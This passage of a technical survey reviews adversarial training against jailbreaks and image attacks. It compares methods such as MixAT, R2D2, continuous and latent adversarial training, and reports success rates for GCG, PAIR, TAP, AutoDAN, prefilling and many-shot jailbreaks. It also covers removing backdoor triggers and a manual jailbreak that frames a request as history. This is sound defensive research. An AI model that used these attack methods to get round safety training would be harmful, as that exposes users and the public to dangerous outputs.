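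Training a model against other risks can reduce the compute an attack needs. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much compute attackers needed to reach a 50% success rate against Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 4 billion parameters. The GCG attack never reached that rate against the original model, but after the model was trained for safety with reinforcement learning, GCG reached it with about 233 trillion arithmetic operations. The same training made the model more robust to a different jailbreak method, especially for requests about disinformation and expert advice.

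### Jailbreak transfer across sizes of chat models

Few studies have given chat models of several sizes the same adversarial training and then tested them on jailbreaks not used in training. Two from 2025 did so with Qwen2.5, but neither covers a range of sizes nearly as wide as Pythia's. A third, *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on short suffixes, but mainly to confirm that the method works on models larger than 7 or 8 billion parameters.

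*MixAT* compared models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Continuous training perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests, rewording training uses paraphrases of the requests, and MixAT, the method the paper proposes, perturbs the embeddings of both the originals and the paraphrases. The table gives the share of 40 harmful requests for which each of five attacks obtained a harmful answer, and the final column gives the average across the attacks. None of the three training methods used any of these attacks. PAIR and TAP use another language model to keep revising a prompt, AutoDAN searches for a prompt with an optimisation algorithm, and the last attack uses jailbreaks written by people.

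| Training | Parameters | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | GCG | Human-written | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14 billion | 82.5% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 70.0% | 100.0% | 73.0% |
| None added | 32 billion | 97.5% | 87.5% | 17.5% | 70.0% | 100.0% | 74.5% |
| Continuous | 14 billion | 72.5% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 28.5% |
| Continuous | 32 billion | 65.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
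| Rewording | 14 billion | 50.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 29.5% |
| Rewording | 32 billion | 92.5% | 80.0% | 55.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 81.5% |
| MixAT | 14 billion | 7.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MixAT | 32 billion | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The two models were about equally vulnerable on average before the added training, so their starting points do not explain the differences afterwards. Continuous training and MixAT transferred slightly better to the larger model. But the test used only 40 requests, so each one is worth 2.5 points, and the two MixAT models differ by only a few requests. The paper also reports that results vary from run to run, especially for models that are neither very robust nor very vulnerable.

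Rewording training shows a much larger difference, in the opposite direction. It greatly reduced the smaller model's vulnerability to everything except GCG, but left the larger model no more robust than before. Poor transfer is probably not the only reason, because even against paraphrases of the kind used in training, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 35.0% of requests, compared with 10.0% for the smaller one. The larger model also still answered 92.0% of harmless requests that sound risky, while the smaller model's rate fell from 99.2% to 71.6%. Both models trained for 300 steps, which seems to have changed the larger one much less.

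*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers three model sizes. Its method trains one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests to provoke the wrong response, and the defender learns when to answer and when to refuse. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. X-Teaming spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, and DAN is a fixed set of jailbreak prompts.

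| Attack | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 88.0% → 62.0% | 88.0% → 80.0% | 76.0% → 66.0% |
| PAIR | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |
| DAN | 51.7% → 33.0% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 21.7% → 10.6% |

Adversarial training helped against all four attacks at every model size, but the gains followed no common pattern across sizes. The smallest model improved most against X-Teaming, and the mid-sized model improved most against AutoDAN. PAIR's success rate fell by about half for the smallest and largest models and by less for the mid-sized one.

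For DAN, the trend with model size depends on how one measures improvement. From the smallest model to the largest, the attack's success rate fell by 36%, 43% and 51% of its original value, but by 18.7, 16.8 and 11.1 percentage points. Larger models therefore seem to benefit more in relative terms but less in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues use relative reductions, and by that measure the average gain across their fixed safety benchmarks rises with size from 33.4% to 39.5% to 44.7%. Because larger models already refused more harmful requests before training, this increase is not clear evidence that adversarial training transfers better to them.

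Results on size are also mixed for chat models without added adversarial training. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of GPT and DeepSeek models, found that GCG's success rate rose from 33.44% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.31% at 32 billion. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, larger models tended to be more robust, but the correlation across only seven models was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an attack success rate of 30.8%, compared with 62.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

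The type of jailbreak may account for some of this disagreement. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that larger chat models were clearly better at resisting simple attacks, but this advantage mostly disappeared against attacks that rely on meaning or extend over several turns. Its proposed explanation is that more capable models are better at following complicated prompts, including malicious ones.

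The attacker's capability also affects comparisons between model sizes. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. PAIR, TAP and X-Teaming all use language models to write their prompts, so if researchers keep the same attacking model while the target grows, the larger target may look more robust only because the attacker is relatively weaker. A fairer test of transfer would also make the attacker more capable as the target grows.

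## Attacks stronger than those used in training

An attacker who knows what kind of attack a developer trained on can use a stronger version of it, with a larger pixel budget, a longer suffix or more optimisation steps. Howe and colleagues, for example, doubled the number of GCG iterations. An attacker can also make more attempts. A model that is robust to one of these changes may not be robust to the others, and many experiments change more than one at a time.

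### Image attacks beyond the training budget

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on L∞ attacks with either the usual budget of 8/255 or a budget of 16/255, and tested each network at both. GAMA is a gradient-based attack, and Square is a gradient-free random search. Three of the training methods are variants of ordinary PGD training. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions on an image and its attacked version, AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training, and FAT stops each attack early.

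| Training method | Training budget | No attack | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 15.2% | 25.1% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 22.9% | 29.5% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% | 18.9% |
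| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% | 28.5% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% | 24.2% |

Networks adversarially trained at 8/255 keep 15% to 20% accuracy when the GAMA attack's budget doubles to 16/255. Normally trained networks lose all their accuracy even at 8/255, so some robustness transfers to the larger budget. With PGD training at 8/255, accuracy under the larger attack is about three fifths of what training at 16/255 achieves.

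Training at the larger budget does not reliably help. It helps with PGD and FAT but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 16 and 9 points, respectively. With TRADES and AWP, it makes the networks worse at everything, including resisting the 16/255 attacks they were trained on.

### When the change alters the picture

At the usual budget of 8/255, an attack changes an image too faintly to alter its correct label. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues show an attacked image of a frog that looks partly like a deer, though training still requires the network to label it a frog. At 32/255, many attacked images look like another class. High-contrast images usually still look like their original class at 16/255, but low-contrast ones may not.

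Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, reduce the problem to two points on a line, 0 and ε, with different labels. A classifier can easily label both correctly, but an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can turn either point into the other. Adversarial training therefore trains the classifier to give both labels at each point. The best the classifier can do is give the more common label everywhere. If 70% of the data is at one point, its error on unaltered inputs is 30%.

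Addepalli and colleagues tried to train at 16/255 without demanding the impossible. Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), raises the budget gradually and trains in the normal way up to 12/255. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of attacked image:

- For the first kind, the attack also has to keep the LPIPS distance from the original small, so the picture should still look the same. The network learns to give the same prediction as on the original.
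- The second kind comes from an ordinary gradient attack, which may change what the picture shows. Here the target is a mixture of the network's predictions on the original and on a strongly attacked version, so the network may partly change its answer.

The next table compares OA-AT with a version that lacks both special treatments, and with two networks from the first table.

| Training | No attack | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
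|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP at 8/255 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 19.7% | 28.5% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| OA-AT | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| OA-AT without the special treatments | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |

OA-AT is no more robust at 16/255 than plain PGD training at that budget, but it is 15 points more accurate on unaltered images. Its special treatment of changed images accounts for only 3 of those points. The rest must come from other parts of the method, such as the gradual increase in budget.

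Low accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 is also hard to interpret, because the attack changes some images so much that a person would relabel them too. Addepalli and colleagues therefore give more weight to Square, which tends to leave the picture recognisable. But Square is a weaker attack, so true accuracy on recognisable images may be lower than accuracy under Square.

Kang and colleagues had found that training with large L∞ budgets reduces robustness to other attacks. OA-AT avoided this on CIFAR-10, where a wide residual network trained with it scored 34.5% against L2 attacks with a budget of 1, compared with 28.9% for one trained with AWP. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 17.4% and 17.1%.

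### Training a network to lose confidence

Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated adversarial training teaches the network to become less certain as the perturbation grows, rather than to keep predicting the correct label. Uncertainty is a sensible output almost anywhere, even at arbitrary points far from any training image, where nobody can say what the right label is. The hope is that the network stays uncertain beyond the training budget, so that the classifier can reject inputs on which its confidence is low.

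```
target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for every class)
λ      = ( 1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε) )^10
```

With ten classes and a perturbation one tenth the size of the budget, λ is 0.35 and the target probability of the correct class is 41%. At half the budget, the target is about 10%, the same as for every other class. The training attack looks for the perturbation that makes the network most confident in a wrong class, because a low-confidence mistake would be rejected anyway. Half of each batch consists of unaltered images with their normal labels. Lowering the target confidence also resolves the two-point example, because the network can be right at both points if it need not be confident about attacked versions of them.

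Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly. The table gives the robust error, here meaning the error rate among images that can pass the threshold under attack. The ordinary adversarially trained networks could also reject inputs.

| Dataset | Training budget → larger test budget | Ordinary adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
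|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 → 0.4 | 1.7% → 100.0% | 7.4% → 11.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.03 → 0.06 | 56.0% → 88.4% | 39.1% → 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 62.7% → 93.7% | 68.4% → 92.4% |

On MNIST, ordinary adversarial training fails completely once the attack budget grows by a third. Tramèr and Boneh found that such networks learn threshold filters, which block pixel changes up to about 0.3 and nothing larger, and this would explain the sudden drop. Confidence calibration prevents the collapse on MNIST and reduces it on SVHN, but does almost nothing on CIFAR-10. Oddly, it did help on CIFAR-10 against attacks in other norms, cutting the error under L2 attacks from 98.4% to 52.2%.

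Some of these gains disappeared under stronger attacks. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) retested the method with stronger adaptive attacks they designed, using a looser threshold that rejected up to 5% of correctly classified images on SVHN and CIFAR-10. On SVHN, with perturbations of 16/255, the method's failure rate was 94.5%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold. On MNIST, the method still had the lower failure rate, at 24.5% compared with 100%.

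### What rejection costs

In these failure rates, rejecting an altered image counts as a success for the defender. Chen and colleagues object that rejection often causes problems. If a self-driving car rejects a speed-limit sign, a person has to step in, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the car has succeeded.

By this standard, confidence-calibrated training does badly. For 99.3% of MNIST test images, Chen and colleagues found a change of at most 0.02 that made the network reject the image, although an ordinary network classifies such images easily. The training formula makes such rejections likely because it lowers the target confidence to 55% for a change of 0.02, which is only one fifteenth of the budget. If these rejections count as failures, the method fails on 99.4% of MNIST images and on all tested SVHN and CIFAR-10 images.

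Chen and colleagues proposed a different rule, which rejects an input if PGD can change the network's prediction within a small radius around it. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker must now push the image past the decision boundary by more than that radius. A network robust up to 0.3 with a rejection radius of 0.1 should therefore withstand attacks of size 0.4. On MNIST, the failure rate at 0.4 fell from 100% to about 10%, even with rejections of very slightly changed images counted as failures.

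The rule achieved less on CIFAR-10 because a radius above about 1.4/255 made the classifier reject too many unaltered images. By the same arithmetic, a radius of 1.4/255 extends protection from 8/255 to roughly 9.4/255, far short of 16/255. The best version still failed on 78% of images at 16/255, compared with 85% for the same network with a confidence threshold. The rule also requires running a PGD attack on every input.

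### A square-root rule for suffix length

For language models, the nearest equivalent of a pixel budget is the length of an adversarial suffix. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more memory and time to optimise, so developers would like to train on short ones. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* argues that training on suffixes with a length on the order of √M is enough to resist suffixes with a length on the order of M.

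The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot. The model reads N worked examples of a task, each a list of d numbers x with an answer y, and then predicts the answer for a new input, the query. In every task y = w · x, where w is a hidden list of weights that changes from task to task. The model is a transformer with one attention layer and no softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into proportions. After a convenient choice of starting weights, its prediction reduces to

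```
prediction = ( average of yᵢ xᵢ over all examples )ᵀ · A · (query)
```

where A is a matrix that the model learns. The attacker appends M more examples with correct answers, then shifts each x by up to ε in the L2 norm to make the prediction as wrong as possible.

Fu and colleagues could not solve this min-max problem directly, so they analysed training on an upper bound of the loss. The solution shows how the model defends itself. If the d numbers are independent with variance 1,

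```
A = a · I,   a = 1 / [ 1 + (d + 1)/(N + M) + ε² · d · M²/(N + M)² ]
```

where M is the training suffix length. For d = 20, N = 40 and ε = √20, the factor a is 0.66 without an attack, 0.16 with five attacked examples and 0.06 with ten. The model becomes robust by shrinking all its predictions toward zero, which limits how far the attacker can move them.

The main result also assumes that suffixes are at most of the same order as N, and that ε grows in proportion to √d. Then, up to constant factors,

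```
error under attack  ≤  O(d) + O(d²/N) + O( N² · M_test² / M_train⁴ )
```

The damage an attack can do grows with M_test², and the squared shrinkage from training grows with M_train⁴. If an attacker goes from 20 tokens to 80, the numerator of the last term rises 16-fold. Increasing the training length from 10 tokens to 20 also raises the denominator 16-fold, so the term stays the same. Doubling the training length therefore offsets a quadrupling of the test length.

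A developer cannot use the rate to determine whether 10 training tokens are enough against 20 test tokens, or whether 50 are needed. The rate also assumes that N is fixed, and a longer original prompt makes the last term larger.

The bound also doesn't prove that the trained model performs well. For independent inputs with variance 1, the full bound is always at least 2d, while a model that ignored its examples and always answered zero would have an error of only d/2, whatever the suffix. The theorem is useful for how its attack term scales, but this scaling is only an upper limit, so training suffixes shorter than √M might also be enough.

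### Whether the theory resembles safety training

Fu and colleagues give several reasons for the comparison. If each token is represented as a vector of zeros with a single 1, replacing a padding token with an adversarial token is an L2 change of fixed size, √2, similar to the bounded shift in the theory. The answers y correspond to the next tokens that a language model predicts. In both kinds of training, the prompt includes the worst suffix that can be found.

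The limit on each shift is essential. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) that without one, an attacker can force this kind of linear transformer to give any answer by replacing a single example. This is possible because the prediction depends on an average, which one extreme value can change by any amount. A limit is reasonable because real attackers must pick tokens from a finite vocabulary.

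Other differences between the theory and practice are harder to dismiss. The theory uses an average, which does not depend on the order of its terms, so a "suffix" would have the same effect anywhere in the prompt. But in the classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained, robustness to strings at the end hardly transferred to strings at the start. In the theory, any large error counts as a successful attack, while a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer. Shrinking every prediction is also a poor model of safety training, which should change only the responses to harmful requests.

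Some evidence suggests that the general pattern holds in less simplified models. Anwar and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on the same sort of regression task and found that adversarial training with three altered examples gave significant robustness to attacks that altered seven. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that, with enough layers and examples, robustness can also transfer to new classification tasks. In that setting, however, the attacker alters the query instead of the examples and has the same budget in training and testing.

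### Training and test lengths on chat models

Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. They used 100 harmful requests, generated ten responses to each attacked prompt, and counted an attack as successful if a judging model found any of the ten harmful. Their smaller test on Vicuna-13B most clearly shows the effect of suffix length. The table shows GCG's success rate.

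| Test suffix length (tokens) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Trained on 5 tokens | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 55% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| Trained on 20 tokens | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 7% |

Training on 5-token suffixes protects well against suffixes of that length, but less well against longer ones. Training on 20-token suffixes is enough for every length tested. Under the square-root rule, a model trained on 20 tokens and attacked with 80 should do about as well as one trained on 5 and attacked with 5. The attacks succeed 6% and 11% of the time, respectively, so the model trained on longer suffixes did slightly better than expected.

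In each of the five smaller models, GCG's success rate and √M_test / M_train had a correlation above 0.7. This is stronger evidence that success rises with test length and falls with training length, as the theory predicts, than that it depends on the square root of test length. Any ratio that changes in those directions would correlate with success, including one in which the two lengths had to grow in proportion.

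The relationship was less consistent for other suffix attacks. It was significant on only some models for BEAST and for GCQ, which searches for suffixes without using the target's gradients. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ. Training on longer suffixes did not always help. BEAST succeeded on 8% to 13% of requests against Mistral-7B trained on 20-token suffixes, and on 12% to 22% when the model was trained on 30-token suffixes.

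The length of the training suffixes mattered least against PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, and was 42% after training on 20 tokens and 55% after 50. Training on longer suffixes seems to add protection mainly against suffix attacks, and only the benefit from the first few tokens carries over to rewritten prompts.

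Shorter suffixes reduced training time moderately. Training Vicuna-7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50.

### More steps and more attempts

The theorem does not account for search effort, because it assumes an attacker who always finds the worst suffix of a given length. GCG does not always find it, and Fu and colleagues ran it for 150 iterations in training and 500 in testing. Every result in the Vicuna-13B table therefore reflects a stronger search. When training and test suffixes both had 5 tokens, the longer search was the main way the test attack was stronger, and GCG still succeeded on only 11% of requests. Extra iterations seem much easier to withstand than extra length, at least for a model trained on very short suffixes.

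Repeated attempts can raise the measured error more for one defence than for another. Stutz and colleagues ran 84 searches against each network on SVHN. For ordinary adversarial training, the best single search gave an error of 52.1%, and combining all 84 raised it to 56.0%. For the confidence-calibrated network, combining them raised the error from 23.6% to 39.1%.

For chat models, an attack's success rate within ten responses per prompt is not enough to predict its success rate within a hundred. Suppose an attack succeeds on 7% of requests within ten responses. If the attack has the same small chance of succeeding on every response to every request, the rate would rise to about 52% within a hundred responses. If 7% of requests are vulnerable and the rest are safe, the rate would stay at 7%.

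## Training language models on perturbed internal representations

Most of the computation in adversarial training of a language model goes into generating attacks in text. Fu and colleagues needed 13.8 hours to train Vicuna-7B on GCG suffixes of 20 tokens. Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang, in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained the same model on perturbed embeddings in about 16 minutes, although other settings may also have differed. The shorter training time is useful only if the resulting robustness transfers to attacks in text.

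### R2D2 and the cost of text attacks

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, introduced an adversarial training method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). The method trains on GCG because it was the most effective attack on robust models. Because GCG took 20 minutes to produce a single attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, R2D2 maintains a pool of 180 attacks and keeps improving them as the model changes. Each training step draws eight attacks from the pool, runs five more GCG iterations on each, and updates the model on the results. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep it varied.

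The update uses two losses for each attacked request:

```
toward loss = −log p( refusal | attacked request )
away loss   = −log( 1 − p( harmful reply | attacked request ) )
```

The toward loss falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely, and the away loss falls as GCG's target reply becomes less likely. A third loss, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model without adversarial training. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model attempts the harmful behaviour.

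| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| AutoDAN | 75.6% | 17.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.5% | 13.7% |
| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% |
| Plain request, no attack | 67.8% | 15.0% |

Robustness transferred well to AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks, but hardly at all to PAIR and TAP, which use another language model to rewrite the request. Zephyr is also a weak baseline because it complied with two thirds of the plain requests. Some of R2D2's advantage therefore probably comes from learning to refuse at all, not from training on attacks.

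The averages also combine very different results for different types of request. For short, self-contained requests, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, while TAP succeeded 78.6% of the time. For requests that came with a passage of background information, R2D2 complied 50.6% of the time without any attack.

Mazeika and colleagues suggested that broad robustness may require training on several different attacks. With text attacks, that would take a lot of computation, since R2D2 training took 16 hours on eight high-end processors with GCG alone.

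### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues kept the toward and away losses but replaced GCG with an attack on embeddings. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful reply h and a refusal r. The attack adds a perturbation δ to the embedding of every token in x and moves it ten times in the direction that makes h more likely. The limit on each token's perturbation is between 5% and 30% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. The training procedure then updates the weights:

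```
attack step:   δ ← δ + α · sign( ∇ log p( h | x + δ ) )

toward loss  = −log p( r | x + δ )
away loss    =  log p( h | x + δ )
utility loss = −log p( good answer | ordinary request )

total = ½ · toward + ½ · away + utility
```

This away loss has no lower limit, so a model can keep reducing it by making an already unlikely reply even less likely. In early experiments, it tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cutoff below which further reductions hardly count. They also tried R2D2's version of the away loss, which cannot fall below zero, but could not get a model that was both robust and useful with it.

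They call this method CAT. A second version, CAPO, measures how far training has shifted the odds between r and h compared with the original model:

```
gap  = log[ p( r | x + δ ) / p0( r | x ) ] − log[ p( h | x + δ ) / p0( h | x ) ]
loss = ( gap − 2 )²
```

Here p0 is the original model's probability. The loss is lowest at a gap of 2, so training does not push the gap wider than that, and CAPO does not need to train on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

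One embedding attack takes 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for one round of GCG in R2D2. The table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Neither version was trained on any of these attacks.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | None added | 70.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
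| | CAT | 5.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, 3.8 billion | None added | 25.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| | CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | None added | 87.5% | 65.0% | 90.0% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | None added | 75.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

Robustness transferred to GCG and AutoDAN on every model, but much less reliably to PAIR. CAT did not lower PAIR's success rate against Phi-3-Mini and lowered it only a little against Mistral, but it cut the rate against Zephyr from 87.5% to 10%. With R2D2, PAIR's success rate in the same test was 60% according to the results table and 40% according to the text, so CAT protected Zephyr better than R2D2 did either way.

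The perturbations seem to cause the gain. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the CAPO training without them, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points on both Gemma and Phi-3-Mini. Training with just one attack step per example lowered it by 62.5 points on Gemma. They also checked for gradient masking by removing the limit on the perturbation. The embedding attack then succeeded against every model, as it should if gradients are not masked.

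They report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and propose embedding attacks as a quick substitute for GCG in evaluations. But all the models in this comparison were versions of Gemma, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies there were only about four. The correlation also doesn't cover PAIR, where transfer was least reliable.

### Latent adversarial training

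Latent adversarial training perturbs a network's hidden activations, the numbers its layers compute from the embeddings. Casper and colleagues used it in 2024 against hidden triggers and unforeseen attacks. Their attacker was untargeted, meaning it only tried to make the correct response less likely. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues instead gave the attacker a specific harmful reply to aim for.

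Sheshadri and colleagues attacked hidden layers partly to save computation. They also hoped that doing so would help remove a model's harmful abilities, because hidden layers represent text more abstractly than embeddings do. Earlier research suggested that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and leaves those abilities in place, where a new prompt can bring them out.

If f(x) is the hidden activations for a request, the attacker and the model have opposite losses:

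```
attacker minimises over δ:  −log p( h | f(x) + δ ) − log( 1 − p( r | f(x) + δ ) ),   with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε
model minimises over θ:     −log p( r | f(x) + δ ) − log( 1 − p( h | f(x) + δ ) ) + loss on ordinary requests
```

The attack perturbs four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit, and only at the request's token positions. In the main jailbreak experiments, it also perturbs the embeddings.

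The table shows success rates against Llama-3-8B. "Refusal training" uses the same toward and away losses but no perturbations. Prefilling writes the start of the model's reply for it, AutoPrompt is an older token search, and many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Attack | None added | Refusal training | Embedding and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
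| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the reduction, except against PAIR, where it made the model more vulnerable and only the perturbations helped. A comparison with the original model would therefore have greatly overstated the contribution of adversarial training. The table has no row for embedding training alone on this model, so it does not show how much the hidden-layer attacks added. In a separate comparison, training with untargeted attacks gave similar protection against some jailbreaks but much worse protection against others.

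On the older Llama-2-7B, the combined training matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. It used over 700 times fewer passes through the network but only about 36 times fewer processor hours, so the pass count overstates the saving in computing time.

Backdoors, which are hidden trigger phrases that make a model behave harmfully, provided a harder test of transfer because the defender does not know the phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five backdoored models to prefer harmless replies, then scored their replies to prompts containing the trigger. One model's score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with ordinary preference training, and to 2.7 when the training included latent attacks. Latent training also greatly improved the other four models' scores, although one reached only about zero.

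The evidence that latent training removes harmful abilities is weaker. In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of it. The retraining restored 74.7% of the lost performance in models without latent training and 59.9% in models with it, so most of the knowledge was evidently still there. Working by hand, they also jailbroke the trained Llama-3 model by presenting a harmful request as a question about history.

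*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) simulates the activations of a jailbroken model without using any jailbreak prompts. Its method starts from activations on requests the model refuses and searches for directions that would lead the model to comply. It then trains a separate mechanism to push such activations back toward refusal while the model is running. Attack success rates were mostly below 5% for six families of jailbreak on three models. During training, the simulated activations covered more and more of the directions that real jailbreaks use, which may explain the protection. If so, the activations produced by the jailbreaks partly resembled those used in training, even though the prompts were new.

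### Why embedding perturbations might protect against text

The perturbations in continuous adversarial training are too small to cover text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues allowed perturbations of at most 0.3 times the average embedding length, while two perpendicular embeddings of average length are about 1.4 times that length apart. Replacing a token with an unrelated one is usually a much larger change than any in training. A suffix attack also adds tokens, which the training attack never does.

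Fu and Wang offer an explanation based on the same simplified system as the square-root rule for suffix length, a linear transformer that solves regression problems from N worked examples. They add an embedding matrix, which converts each example's inputs into new coordinates. The training attack shifts these coordinates by up to ε, while the test attack shifts the original inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ. They prove that

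```
error under attack  ≤  O( (1 + M·ρ²/N²) · (σ1⁴ + ... + σd⁴) / (σmin⁴ + ε⁴) )  +  O(1)
```

where the singular values σ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches different directions. If every singular value is 1, raising ε from 0 to 2 divides the first term by 17. Larger perturbations of the embeddings in training thus lower the bound on the damage from attacks on the inputs.

The model achieves this by shrinking its predictions toward zero, as it does with suffix training. With 20 inputs per example, 40 examples and an embedding matrix that leaves the inputs unchanged, it multiplies its estimate by 0.66 without perturbations and by 0.05 when ε is 1. This makes the bound less reassuring, because it can hold for a model that barely uses its examples. The bound also falls with ε only if the singular values stay the same, and training can change them. There is an incentive for training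 to stretch the embeddings, because that would make a perturbation of fixed size relatively smaller.

Fu and Wang also applied continuous training to six chat models. The table shows average attack success over five tries per prompt. The win rate is the share of ordinary requests for which a judging model rated the chat model's answer above an older reference model's.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Win rate |
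|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

PAIR succeeded much less often here than in the 2024 tests, but the models also gave much worse answers. Mistral, which had hardly improved against PAIR in 2024, now resisted it well, but its answers to ordinary requests almost always lost to the reference model's. Some of this robustness may come from the models being less able or willing to answer in general.

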